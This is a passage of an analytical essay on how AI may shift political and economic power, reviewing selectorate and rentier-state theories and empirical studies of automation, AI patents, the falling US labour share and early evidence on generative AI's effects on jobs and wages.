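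The theory is harder to apply to democracies, where electoral law sets the size of the coalition. A government needs roughly half the votes whether or not the voters have jobs, so AI shrinks the coalition only if it helps a leader rig or ignore elections. Some evidence suggests that coalition size matters even within one country. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and electricity. If rulers shed most of their soldiers and officials, needed no new supporters and still spent as much on the general public as before, that would contradict the theory.

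### States that don't live off their people

Even a ruler with few supporters has a reason to keep people healthy and educated if the state depends on taxing their earnings. A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource it owns or controls, usually oil, so its ruler has less reason to do this. In their 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add such "free resources" and the possibility of revolt to selectorate theory. Freedoms such as speech and assembly make people more productive, but also help them organise against the government. A ruler facing a threat of revolt can either expand these freedoms to satisfy people or cut them to make organising harder. Free resources make cuts more attractive to rulers with small coalitions of supporters, a pattern their statistical tests support. Without a threat of revolt, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect free resources to leave these freedoms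 unchanged.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. In their account, once AI brings in the money, schools no longer generate enough revenue to cover their cost. The state gets its revenue from taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and its citizens are in the same position as people in an oil state. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

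Oil states vary widely in how they treat their people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute welfare states like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, did better still, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person.

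Drago and Laine doubt that most countries could escape in either of these ways. They think few have institutions like Norway's, and they expect AI surveillance and drones to make revolts hopeless. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. The commenter also finds it implausible that AI would stop improving at the point where it could do every job but was not yet dangerous in itself.

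Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money for warning signs of the curse. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country (mostly rich economies) in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They think a rise in the corporate tax share towards the oil figures would show that the curse was developing. But Norway is their main success story, and a democracy that taxed AI companies heavily to pay for schools would show the same rise. Spending is a better test. If governments came to depend on AI revenue and kept paying for schools and health care, the argument would have failed in those countries.

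### Owners who no longer have to delegate

Business owners also depend on other people, partly for what those people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can record and process that knowledge.

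In the model, a head office works with two local managers, who might run cafés for a chain. Contracts can't cover everything, so how much effort people put in depends partly on what they could earn if the partnership broke down. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because that knowledge would still earn her money if she split from the chain. If the chain owned the café, she would have less reason to learn them, and the chain would work no harder, because the café's ovens are no use to it without her knowledge. The business as a whole therefore does better if she owns the café.

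If AI can transfer her knowledge to head office, this argument no longer holds. Central ownership is then sure to produce more in total when:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's value, before that increase, that she could get on her own. λ has to exceed 1.3 when α = 0.1 and 2.5 when α = 0.5.

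Head offices also have limited attention. With 100 cafés and α = 0.1, if a head office can follow only 20 of them, centralisation is more efficient only when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 5.5. If AI lets it follow 80, the threshold falls to about 1.4. Both conditions are about efficiency, so owners in the model can have a reason to centralise even if they don't want power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also pass head office's knowledge down to managers, which would make independence easier. They still expect centralisation where the local businesses depend heavily on each other.

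Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several forces that could hold back centralization. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how to read a face or handle a very rare case. Distance can also matter. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to operate without waiting for instructions from Earth. Competition law can block mergers, licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that the technical limits should affect a shrinking part of the economy. They also cite studies in which a single AI agent did better than several working together, but those studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier.

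Their early evidence comes mostly from older computer systems. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and bake. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That fits the model, but sales can concentrate for other reasons, and a large chain can still leave many decisions to local managers.

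In workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) also list AI start-ups as examples of centralised organisations. They quote a founder of one, Gamma, whose marketing lead used a language model to analyse thousands of customer interactions herself. This sounds more like local autonomy than central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing their main prediction more directly, by checking whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre. If local managers gained discretion instead, that would be evidence against the prediction.

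### Rights people already have

People don't necessarily lose their rights when the powerful stop needing them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once the poor have it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to shut people out of politics once they have votes and parties. Because of this assumption, their model can explain how people got the vote but can't be used to predict whether they would lose it. Courts and property rights could last too, so a worker who lost her job to AI would still own her house and pension fund. Retired people already have little labour to withhold, and democracies pay them large pensions anyway.

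The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, though. The poor in the model distrust a promise of transfers because the rich can break it when the threat passes. If AI made it easy to cancel elections as well, the vote would protect the poor no better than the promise does. Pensioners are also a weaker example than they look, because the workers around them expect to retire one day and so have their own reason to protect pensions.

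AI could make existing rights more useful. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that cheap expertise would let ordinary citizens check politicians' claims and conduct, which now takes time and skill. A project launched by activists in Brazil in 2016 uses software called Rosie to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which using AI improved political knowledge, but only about as much as an ordinary internet search did. He adds that the benefit depends on AI systems serving their users, without AI companies slanting the answers.

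Page also describes how AI could help rulers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 people. AI could do much of that work at a fraction of the cost, and the regime would no longer depend on the cooperation of 280,000 people. Better-informed citizens could offset some of this, but exposing an official's lie matters only if voters or courts can still punish the official.

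Those who expect rights to last also predict that established democracies will keep holding competitive elections and spending on their people, even as the state depends less on those people's work. If several democracies stopped doing either as that dependence fell, it would seriously weaken the case that rights will last.

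## Automation and the labour share before generative AI

The political models start from machines taking over paid work. Firms were already replacing workers with machines decades before ChatGPT, and the labour share fell over those decades. In the United States it stayed at around 64% for a long time, recovering after each dip, until it fell in the early 2000s and did not recover. The blog Conversable Economist (2024) puts it at about 57% for the last 15 years or so. The economists Grossman and Oberfield date the low point to 2013, at about 56%, with a small recovery by 2020. Generative AI can't have caused any of this, so the fall can be used to test the effect of earlier machines.

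### Cheaper machines, or different firms

The best-known explanation for the fall in the labour share is that machines got cheaper. Using national income statistics from 59 countries, Karabarbounis and Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013) that the labour share of the world's corporate sector fell by five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. It trended down in 42 of the countries. Over the same period, the price of investment goods, such as machinery and computers, fell by 25% relative to consumer goods.

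Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries and found that the labour share had usually fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster. This pattern implies an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of about 1.25. In the constant-elasticity formula, a 25% fall in the cost of capital then multiplies the capital share by 0.75^(1 − σ), or about 1.075. If owners start with 36% of income, they end up with 38.7%. That gain of 2.7 points is roughly half of the five-point fall in the labour share, the same proportion that Karabarbounis and Neiman report.

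The result depends on σ being above 1, and most other estimates are below 1. At σ = 0.8, the same fall in prices would cut the owners' share from 36% to 34%, so cheaper machines would have raised workers' share and left more of its decline to explain. Karabarbounis and Neiman defend their estimate on the grounds that they use long-run differences between many countries, whereas most earlier studies followed one country over time. This is reasonable, since firms need years to reorganise around new machines. But countries where machines got cheaper quickly may also have differed in other ways, and Karabarbounis and Neiman could check only some of these differences.

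In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied how income shifts between firms within an industry. Suppose an industry has one very productive firm that pays 40% of its income to workers, and many ordinary firms that pay 70%. If the productive firm earns half the industry's income, the labour share is 55%. If it grows to earn 70% of the industry's income, the labour share falls to 49%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays to workers or replaced anyone with a machine.

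Autor and colleagues tested this idea on firm-level records from the US Economic Census going back to 1982. Sales had become more concentrated, the labour share had fallen most in the industries where concentration rose most, and the fall came mainly from sales moving between firms. They found similar patterns in other countries. These findings count against the view that the typical firm replaced workers with machines. Technology may still have contributed, because software may let the best firms take over a market. For the question of who gains power, the fact that the gains went to the owners of a few large firms matters much more than whether they came through machines or market share.

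### What robots did to jobs and pay

Robots allow a more precise test because economists can count them. The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without a human operator and its owner can reprogram it for several manual jobs, such as welding and packing, so a textile loom doesn't count.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) combined these counts for 19 industries with employment records for US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They scored each zone's exposure to robots based on which industries employed its people before the robots arrived. A zone with a fifth of its workers in an industry that added five robots per thousand workers would score 1 from that industry. American firms might buy robots for reasons other than better technology, such as bad labour relations, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used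 the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them to isolate the effect of better technology.

The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in the average commuting zone, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Their national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because other areas gain when robots make cars cheaper and some of the profits go to people who live elsewhere. They calculated these gains with a model of trade between zones, so the national estimates rest on more assumptions than the local ones.

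The local result held up in several checks. The exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. Car makers own 38% of the robots, but the effect remains when the car industry is excluded. The industries that bought robots were mostly not the ones that lost out to Chinese imports or offshoring. However, the method can't rule out some other shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and America.

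Many people dispute the finding. The blogger Noah Smith calls it an outlier and lists papers that reach the opposite conclusion. The Economic Policy Institute, replying to an earlier version, argued that policy on trade, unions and unemployment had held down American wages, and that there was little evidence that robots had. Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries, found that robots raised productivity and wages while reducing the employment of low-skill workers. In Germany, robots destroyed fewer manufacturing jobs than in the United States, and growth in other local jobs made up for the loss.

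Some of this disagreement comes from what each study compares. Firms tend to buy robots after a period of growth, so simply comparing buyers with other firms makes robots appear to create jobs, and it misses the workers whom the buyers' competitors lay off. The German result is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the harm depends on what other opportunities the local economy offers.

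Even if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, the national effect was small: one person in 500 (0.2 percentage points) lost a job over about 15 years. They also found that industries with more robots had lower labour shares and higher output per worker, as their task model predicts, but this was a correlation between industries and not part of the natural experiment. In their data, the machines that took over people's tasks reduced jobs and wages, but other kinds of capital, including ordinary computers, did not.

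### Which workers lost, and what owners gained

Robots are one kind of automation among many. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure all of it by its effect on the tasks people do. Robohub, reposting an account of the study, reports that they divided Americans into about 500 demographic groups and followed their pay from 1980 to 2016. The *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022) defines a group's task displacement as a sum over industries of three numbers multiplied together:

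share of the group's earnings that comes from the industry × the group's specialisation in routine jobs there, relative to other workers × the percentage fall in the industry's labour share

If a group earns 30% of its wages in an industry and is twice as specialised in routine jobs as the average worker there, a 20% fall in the industry's labour share would give the group a displacement of 12% from that industry. Acemoglu says displacement alone explains 50% to 70% of the changes in pay inequality between groups.

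Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are better evidence about which workers lost than about how much income moved to owners. Their measure of task displacement uses the fall in each industry's labour share, so it can't independently show that automation caused the fall. If a monopolist raised prices and cut the labour share of its industry, the formula would count that as task displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also run the calculation using only the part of each industry's fall that they can tie to automation. They also conclude that wage inequality can rise a lot while productivity rises only modestly, which is the "so-so" automation of their earlier model.

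*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) also models how automation affects the owners of capital. In the model, the return on capital stays higher after automation, so owners keep part of the gain, wealth becomes more unequal, and wages at the bottom can stagnate. If savers instead supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the old rate of return, the return would eventually fall back to that rate and workers would receive the gains.

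Moll and colleagues' argument depends on returns that include those on productive assets. They say these returns rose even though interest rates, which are returns on safe assets, fell for most of this period. They attribute part of the rise in income and wealth inequality to automation. This result comes from fitting a model to past trends, so it shows that the mechanism could have worked this way, but other models might fit the same trends. Still, it is one of the few attempts to trace the effects of automation through to the concentration of wealth.

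### AI patents in European regions

In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) ran the closest test of AI itself on data from this period. They counted patent applications for technologies such as machine learning and image recognition between 2000 and 2017, assigned each to the applicant's region, and compared the stock of patents per worker with the share of regional income paid to employees. The average region had only 7.4 patents per million workers, and the median region had fewer than one.

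They found that each doubling of a region's AI patents is associated with a 0.5% to 1.6% lower labour share, or about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points at the average share of 52%. The percentages are slightly too high because they come from multiplying an elasticity for small changes by 100. Compounding the same elasticities over a full doubling gives 0.35% to 1.1%. A later column, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026), describes the sample as 238 regions in 21 countries and gives the effect as 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, which is nearly twice as large and isn't supported by the regressions.

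Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole 17 years. AI was therefore associated with the decline, but it could explain only a very small part of it before 2018.

It is uncertain whether AI caused even that much. The regressions control for permanent differences between regions, anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, and other patents, investment, research spending and productivity. Other kinds of patents go with a higher labour share, which makes it less likely that AI patents are just a sign of an innovative region. But there is no natural experiment, nor anything comparable to using robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in America.

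Patents also show where firms invent AI, which may be far from where employers use it. A company in Munich can patent a system that replaces clerks in Lisbon. A multinational might also register patents and book its profits in the same low-tax region, which would lower the labour share there without any automation. Ireland has one of the largest estimated effects, a fall of 0.17 to 0.60 points, and I expect this problem to be worst there.

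The results by skill cover 2010 to 2017. A doubling of AI patents is associated with a fall of about 3% in the income shares of high- and medium-skill workers and about 2% in that of low-skill workers. AI patents had no clear link to employment among high- or medium-skill workers, so Minniti and colleagues infer that AI held down their pay. For low-skill workers, a slight rise in employment offset some of the loss.

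This ordering is less certain than the overall result because the margins of error for the three groups overlap. The researchers also lacked direct data on regional pay by skill, so they estimated it from national averages and each region's mix of industries. Their follow-up, *AI innovation and labor market polarization* (2026), finds that AI lowered the wage costs of high-skill workers relative to low-skill ones by nearly 7%, but attributes this about equally to pay and employment. Both papers suggest that AI hits educated workers at least as hard as others, whereas robots mostly displaced people in routine manual jobs.

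### What counts as labour income

All these studies take the labour share as given, but statisticians have to decide whose income counts as pay. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein recalls that the little he made as a self-employed musician felt like earnings, not profits. The income of a law firm's partners is harder to classify.

The table below uses an example economy with an income of 100, of which employees get 56, the self-employed 10, owners of housing 8 and companies 26. Each row changes one decision and keeps the others the same.

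| Decision | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Count only employees' pay | 56 ÷ 100 | 56% |
| Treat 7 of the self-employed's 10 as pay | 63 ÷ 100 | 63% |
| Treat 4 of company profit as pay for owners who manage their firms | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Treat 5 of research and software spending as a running cost, not an investment | 56 ÷ 95 | 59% |
| Subtract 15 for depreciation | 56 ÷ 85 | 66% |
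| Leave out housing | 56 ÷ 92 | 61% |

Any one of these choices moves the labour share by three to ten points, while the decline that economists are trying to explain is only five to seven. Raising or lowering the share equally in every year doesn't create a decline, but a change in how people take their pay can. If the pay that owner-managers take as profit rises from 1 to 4 points of total income, perhaps because profits are taxed more lightly, the measured labour share falls by three points even though nobody's work or income has changed.

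Looking only at companies removes most of the measurement problems caused by self-employment and housing. Karabarbounis and Neiman still found a fall of five percentage points among companies, so self-employment and housing can't explain all of the decline. Restricting the data this way doesn't solve the problem of owner-managers, because they can run companies too. Minniti and colleagues count only employees' pay, so a region where firms replaced employees with freelancers would show a falling labour share even if the freelancers earned just as much.

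Another dispute is over how to count spending on research and software. When statisticians treat it as investment, they add it to national income and credit it to capital, while wages stay the same, so labour's share falls. This treatment seems right for a question about power, since firms own their patents and code. But a fall in the labour share that happens because firms own more code is not evidence that robots replaced workers.

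As AI spreads, spending on chips that lose their value in a few years could raise depreciation and make the usual labour share diverge from the share after depreciation. If depreciation rose from 15 to 20 in the example while employees' pay fell from 56 to 54, the usual labour share would fall by two points, but the share after depreciation would rise from 66% to 67.5%. The second measure excludes the money owners need to replace worn-out machines, since they can't spend it on themselves. In a later paper, Karabarbounis and Neiman found that both measures had fallen in most countries, so the past decline isn't just a result of depreciation.

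### Too many explanations

Even if the fall in the labour share is real, automation is only one of several proposed causes. Grossman and Oberfield's *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) reviews studies of technology, globalisation, market power, weaker unions and a changing workforce. It concludes that together the studies explain the fall "many times over", because the contributions they attribute to each cause add up to far more than 100%.

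One reason is that the causes overlap. Cheap computers may help the largest firms grow, and competition from imports may push a factory to automate, so two studies can attribute the same percentage point of the fall in the labour share to different causes. Another is that most studies compare industries or regions, so they miss any effect common to all the industries or regions compared.

Trade alone doesn't seem to explain the decline well. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the labour share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where it should have risen if rich countries had simply moved their labour-intensive work to poorer ones. Most of the decline also happened within industries rather than through shifts between them. Weaker unions may well have mattered in America, and economists have blamed deregulation for part of Europe's decline in the 1980s, but it is harder to see how these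 changes could explain a fall in 42 countries with very different labour laws.

Rising market power is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in the labour share. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that markups, the gap between prices and costs, generally rose and contributed to the decline, but allowing for this barely changed their estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In their model, a given fall in the labour share brings the average household large gains if it comes from cheaper machines, but a small loss if it comes from higher markups.

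Grossman and co-authors argue in Equitable Growth's *The productivity slowdown and labor's income share* that slower productivity growth since the 1970s may also have lowered the labour share. If so, this is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation, in which automation raises productivity while lowering the labour share.

Automation probably explains a substantial part of the decline in the labour share, but there is no good reason to think it explains most of it. The estimate that cheaper capital caused half the decline includes machines that replaced nobody, and it depends on a value of σ that few other studies find. It could also understate automation's effect, since a machine can take over a task without investment goods getting cheaper. The robot study gives stronger causal evidence, but robots were too rare to affect national income much.

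### Are robots a guide to general-purpose AI?

The earlier evidence is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Robots took over a narrow set of tasks in a few industries, and most displaced workers could look for jobs that no robot could do. A model that can write, program and answer customers could take over tasks in many industries at once. Robots were also slow to install. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that about two thirds of the cost goes to local specialists who set up, program and maintain the machines. Companies also need time to reorganise around AI, but they don't need a technician to physically install each copy.

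In the past, new tasks replaced the ones that were automated. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) gives two reasons why new tasks may not keep up with AI. AI may improve faster than firms and schools can adapt, and it automates the cognitive work where new tasks have mostly appeared. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and in the same model labour keeps its share if AI creates enough work for people to do alongside it.

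The comparison also depends on AI affecting jobs the way robots did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, robots reduced employment and ordinary computers didn't, even though firms bought both to raise output. An AI system that does the accounts alone resembles a robot, while one that helps an accountant work faster resembles a computer. The same model can do either, depending on how good it is and how the firm uses it.

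## Income, jobs and wages since generative AI

Economists now have about four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over that time, American income has shifted towards owners of capital, and the shift has recently sped up. Economists who try to isolate AI's effect disagree about whether it has raised or lowered employment and pay.

### Two American measures

The US government publishes two easily confused measures of workers' share of income. The record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which tracks the share of nonfarm business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cited this number in a November speech (Reuters, 2026).

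The Commerce Department's measure is lower. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Commerce Department counts only employees' pay and divides it by all the income in the economy, including rents on housing. The three-point gap between the two measures therefore reflects how they are defined, not a fall over the summer. On the business measure, workers' share in the third quarter was 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points, lower than a year earlier.

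A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the business measure peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was 55.3% in early 2025, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), and has since fallen below 54%.

The exact speed of the recent fall in the labour share is uncertain. The figures in that article imply a fall of about 3% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, updated in November, shows a fall of 1.4%. Revisions to the data probably explain the difference. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital account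 for part of the long decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

Pay has not risen to make up for labour's smaller share. After inflation, hourly compensation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter. Autor and Kausik estimated that average wages in the United States usually rise when labour's share falls, which did not happen over this period. But one year is a weak test of that pattern, especially when oil prices pushed up inflation.

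### Is AI already the cause?

Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, reports that output grew 1.7% in the second quarter while hours worked rose only 0.3%, and that profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that "productivity growth protects margins, not income," but he thinks AI has had little to do with this so far, since most of the productivity gains predate the AI boom.

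The return on capital also rose too early for generative AI to be the original cause. According to Phillips, JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that returns in the nonfinancial corporate sector rose around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, and have stayed at that higher level.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the decline since 2020. They are less convincing about the past year, when Barr says the decline was particularly steep, because a change in 2020 doesn't explain why it got faster in 2025. Barr himself sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far.

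Daco doesn't expect the labour share to stop at 50%. He compares the AI boom to the 1990s, when a few companies at the technological frontier took the early gains. Cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages rose. If AI follows the same course, the present fall could be temporary, though he sees no guarantee of that.

### Data centres instead of factories

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Paul Krugman argues that AI can reduce workers' share of income even if it never replaces anyone. He says spending on data centres is displacing investment that would have employed many more people, an effect economists call crowding out. When the economy is close to full employment, a surge in borrowing pushes up interest rates, and other investors drop projects that are no longer profitable.

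One forecast has the largest cloud companies spending more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) concludes that this money will employ about ten million fewer workers than it otherwise would have. The estimate is based on a 200-megawatt data centre for training AI, which costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money invested elsewhere would support about 11,700 jobs. Krugman expects employers to need workers less, so that wages grow more slowly or even fall, but he doesn't expect ten million more people to be unemployed.

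In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) shows that investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while the share going to all other business investment has fallen. In the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too, because money from abroad paid for much of the boom. Krugman sees no such inflow now. Higher interest rates also don't slow AI spending much, because borrowing costs matter less for chips, which lose their value quickly, than for long-lived assets such as buildings.

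This fits Yango's model, in which the effect of AI on pay depends partly on how fast investors add ordinary buildings and machines. Krugman claims they are adding fewer.

The figure of ten million seems too high to me. It is based on the assumption that every dollar spent on data centres would have gone to other American investment. If half of that spending is additional investment, the loss is five million. The loss also depends on which projects investors drop. Krugman names housing as one of the main sectors affected, but a finished house employs almost nobody, so building fewer houses reduces construction work but eliminates few permanent jobs. Nor does a fall in other investment during the data-centre boom prove that the boom caused it. Central banks had raised interest rates to fight inflation before the boom took off, which would have held back housing and factories too.

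If Krugman is right, wages are being depressed by the building boom rather than by what AI can do. Spending on data centres would have the same effect even if the chips were useless. If investors lost interest in AI, the money would go back to other projects, whereas a firm that had replaced its clerks with software would have no reason to rehire them.

### Twenty-nine cents of each extra dollar

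In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) provide the most direct estimate of how AI divides income. They used administrative records covering over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. For each industry in each state, they calculated how much of the work AI could affect, based on the mix of occupations before the pandemic. For example, the oil industries in Texas and Oklahoma employ different mixes of programmers and bid writers, so AI could affect one more than the other.

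They then used difference-in-differences to compare how these state industries changed over time. Their calculation removes anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a new state tax, and anything that affected an industry nationwide, such as a change in the oil price. The result shows whether the more exposed industries in a state did better or worse than one would expect from their state and industry.

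Writing about the study in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (roughly the gap between a typical industry and a clearly more exposed one) had raised output by about 10%, employment by 3.9% and the total wage bill by 4.8%. The percentage increase in output was about twice the increase in total wages.

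From these numbers they calculate that workers get 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Suppose an industry produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, which is the labour share they assume. Output then rises by 10. The wage bill rises by 4.8% of 60, or 2.88. Workers therefore receive:

0.6 × 4.8 / 10 = 0.288

Workers received about 29 cents per dollar, compared with the 60 cents they would have received if the labour share had stayed at 60%. Makridis and Johnston say the rest goes to capital as profits, though some of it must also cover taxes and worn-out equipment.

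They also say that this reduces the labour share by "five percentage points", which is a mistake. Workers now get 62.88 out of 110, or 57.2%, so the share has fallen 2.8 percentage points from 60%. In relative terms, that is a fall of about 5% (4.7%).

The result also depends heavily on the size of the output gain, which the working paper's abstract gives as 7%, not 10%. If the wage bill still rose by 4.8%, workers would get 41 cents of each extra dollar and the labour share would fall by 1.2 points, less than half the fall with a 10% gain.

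The effects also differed by type of exposure. In jobs where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4% and wages rose too. In jobs where AI can do tasks alone, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model predicts a similar pattern, with higher demand for labour in the first group and task displacement in the second.

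Workers also gained more in states where people changed jobs more often. Makridis and Johnston split the states by job turnover before AI arrived and found that the employment gains were concentrated in the high-turnover states. In low-turnover states, employment didn't rise and wages rose less. Makridis and Johnston conclude that governments should make it easier to change jobs, for instance by relaxing occupational licensing, rather than limit AI.

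### Effects that start in 2021

These results begin in 2021, a year or more before ChatGPT, which is the biggest problem with attributing them to AI. Makridis and Johnston reply that businesses already had AI tools by 2021, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers and Jasper for marketing, and that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139% that year.

I don't find this convincing. Copilot was available only as a limited preview from mid-2021, and venture capital boomed in almost everything that year. I doubt that tools few firms had yet adopted could have measurably raised the output of whole industries.

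The pandemic is a more likely explanation than AI for at least the early part of the effect. The work AI can do is mostly desk work, which people can also do from home, so industries with a lot of it may have recovered faster. The controls account for a nationwide boom in software, but not for one that was bigger in Texas than in Ohio because remote workers and companies moved to Texas. The lack of an effect from 2017 to 2020 fits both explanations, since the pandemic would also have affected these industries differently only after that. A clear acceleration after 2022, as language models spread, would be better evidence that AI was responsible.

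Exposure to AI is also only a guess at where firms use it. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, used surveys of actual use. Within states, industries whose workers reported more AI use had stronger output growth after 2020, while the link to employment was positive but imprecise. The link to output growth disappeared when they used a survey of businesses that breaks down AI use by industry but not by state. They call their estimates descriptive. The surveys came years after the growth began, so fast-growing industries may have adopted AI because they had money to spend on it.

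Even a correct estimate would not measure the national effect, because an exposed industry in Texas may grow by taking customers from the same industry in Oklahoma.

### What happened to individual workers

Other economists follow workers or occupations instead of industries. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys on chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours. It finds no effect on either in any occupation and rules out effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but little of that gain translated into higher pay.

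*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, extends the comparison to two years after ChatGPT's launch. It still finds no effect, though it can now rule out only effects larger than 2%. The result holds for heavy users, early adopters and people in early-career jobs. Employers did create new tasks, such as overseeing AI systems, and some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

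In the United States, young people entering occupations exposed to AI have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25, using payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all jobs. The gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and it appears where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. The study found no divergence in base pay.

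Other causes could produce such a gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that exposure to AI may overlap with overhiring during the pandemic, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Nemecek, summarising a University of Pittsburgh study, also cites cutbacks at technology companies after their pandemic expansion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Their main sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it may miss young people hired by new companies. I think AI probably explains some of the gap, partly because the pattern by age and type of use is hard to explain with interest rates or remote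 work.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found the opposite combination, with lower pay and no clear change in employment. They studied knowledge-intensive services in the United States, such as finance, information and professional services, and compared jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th. After ChatGPT's release, real median wages in the more exposed jobs fell by 4.9% relative to the less exposed jobs by 2025. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%.

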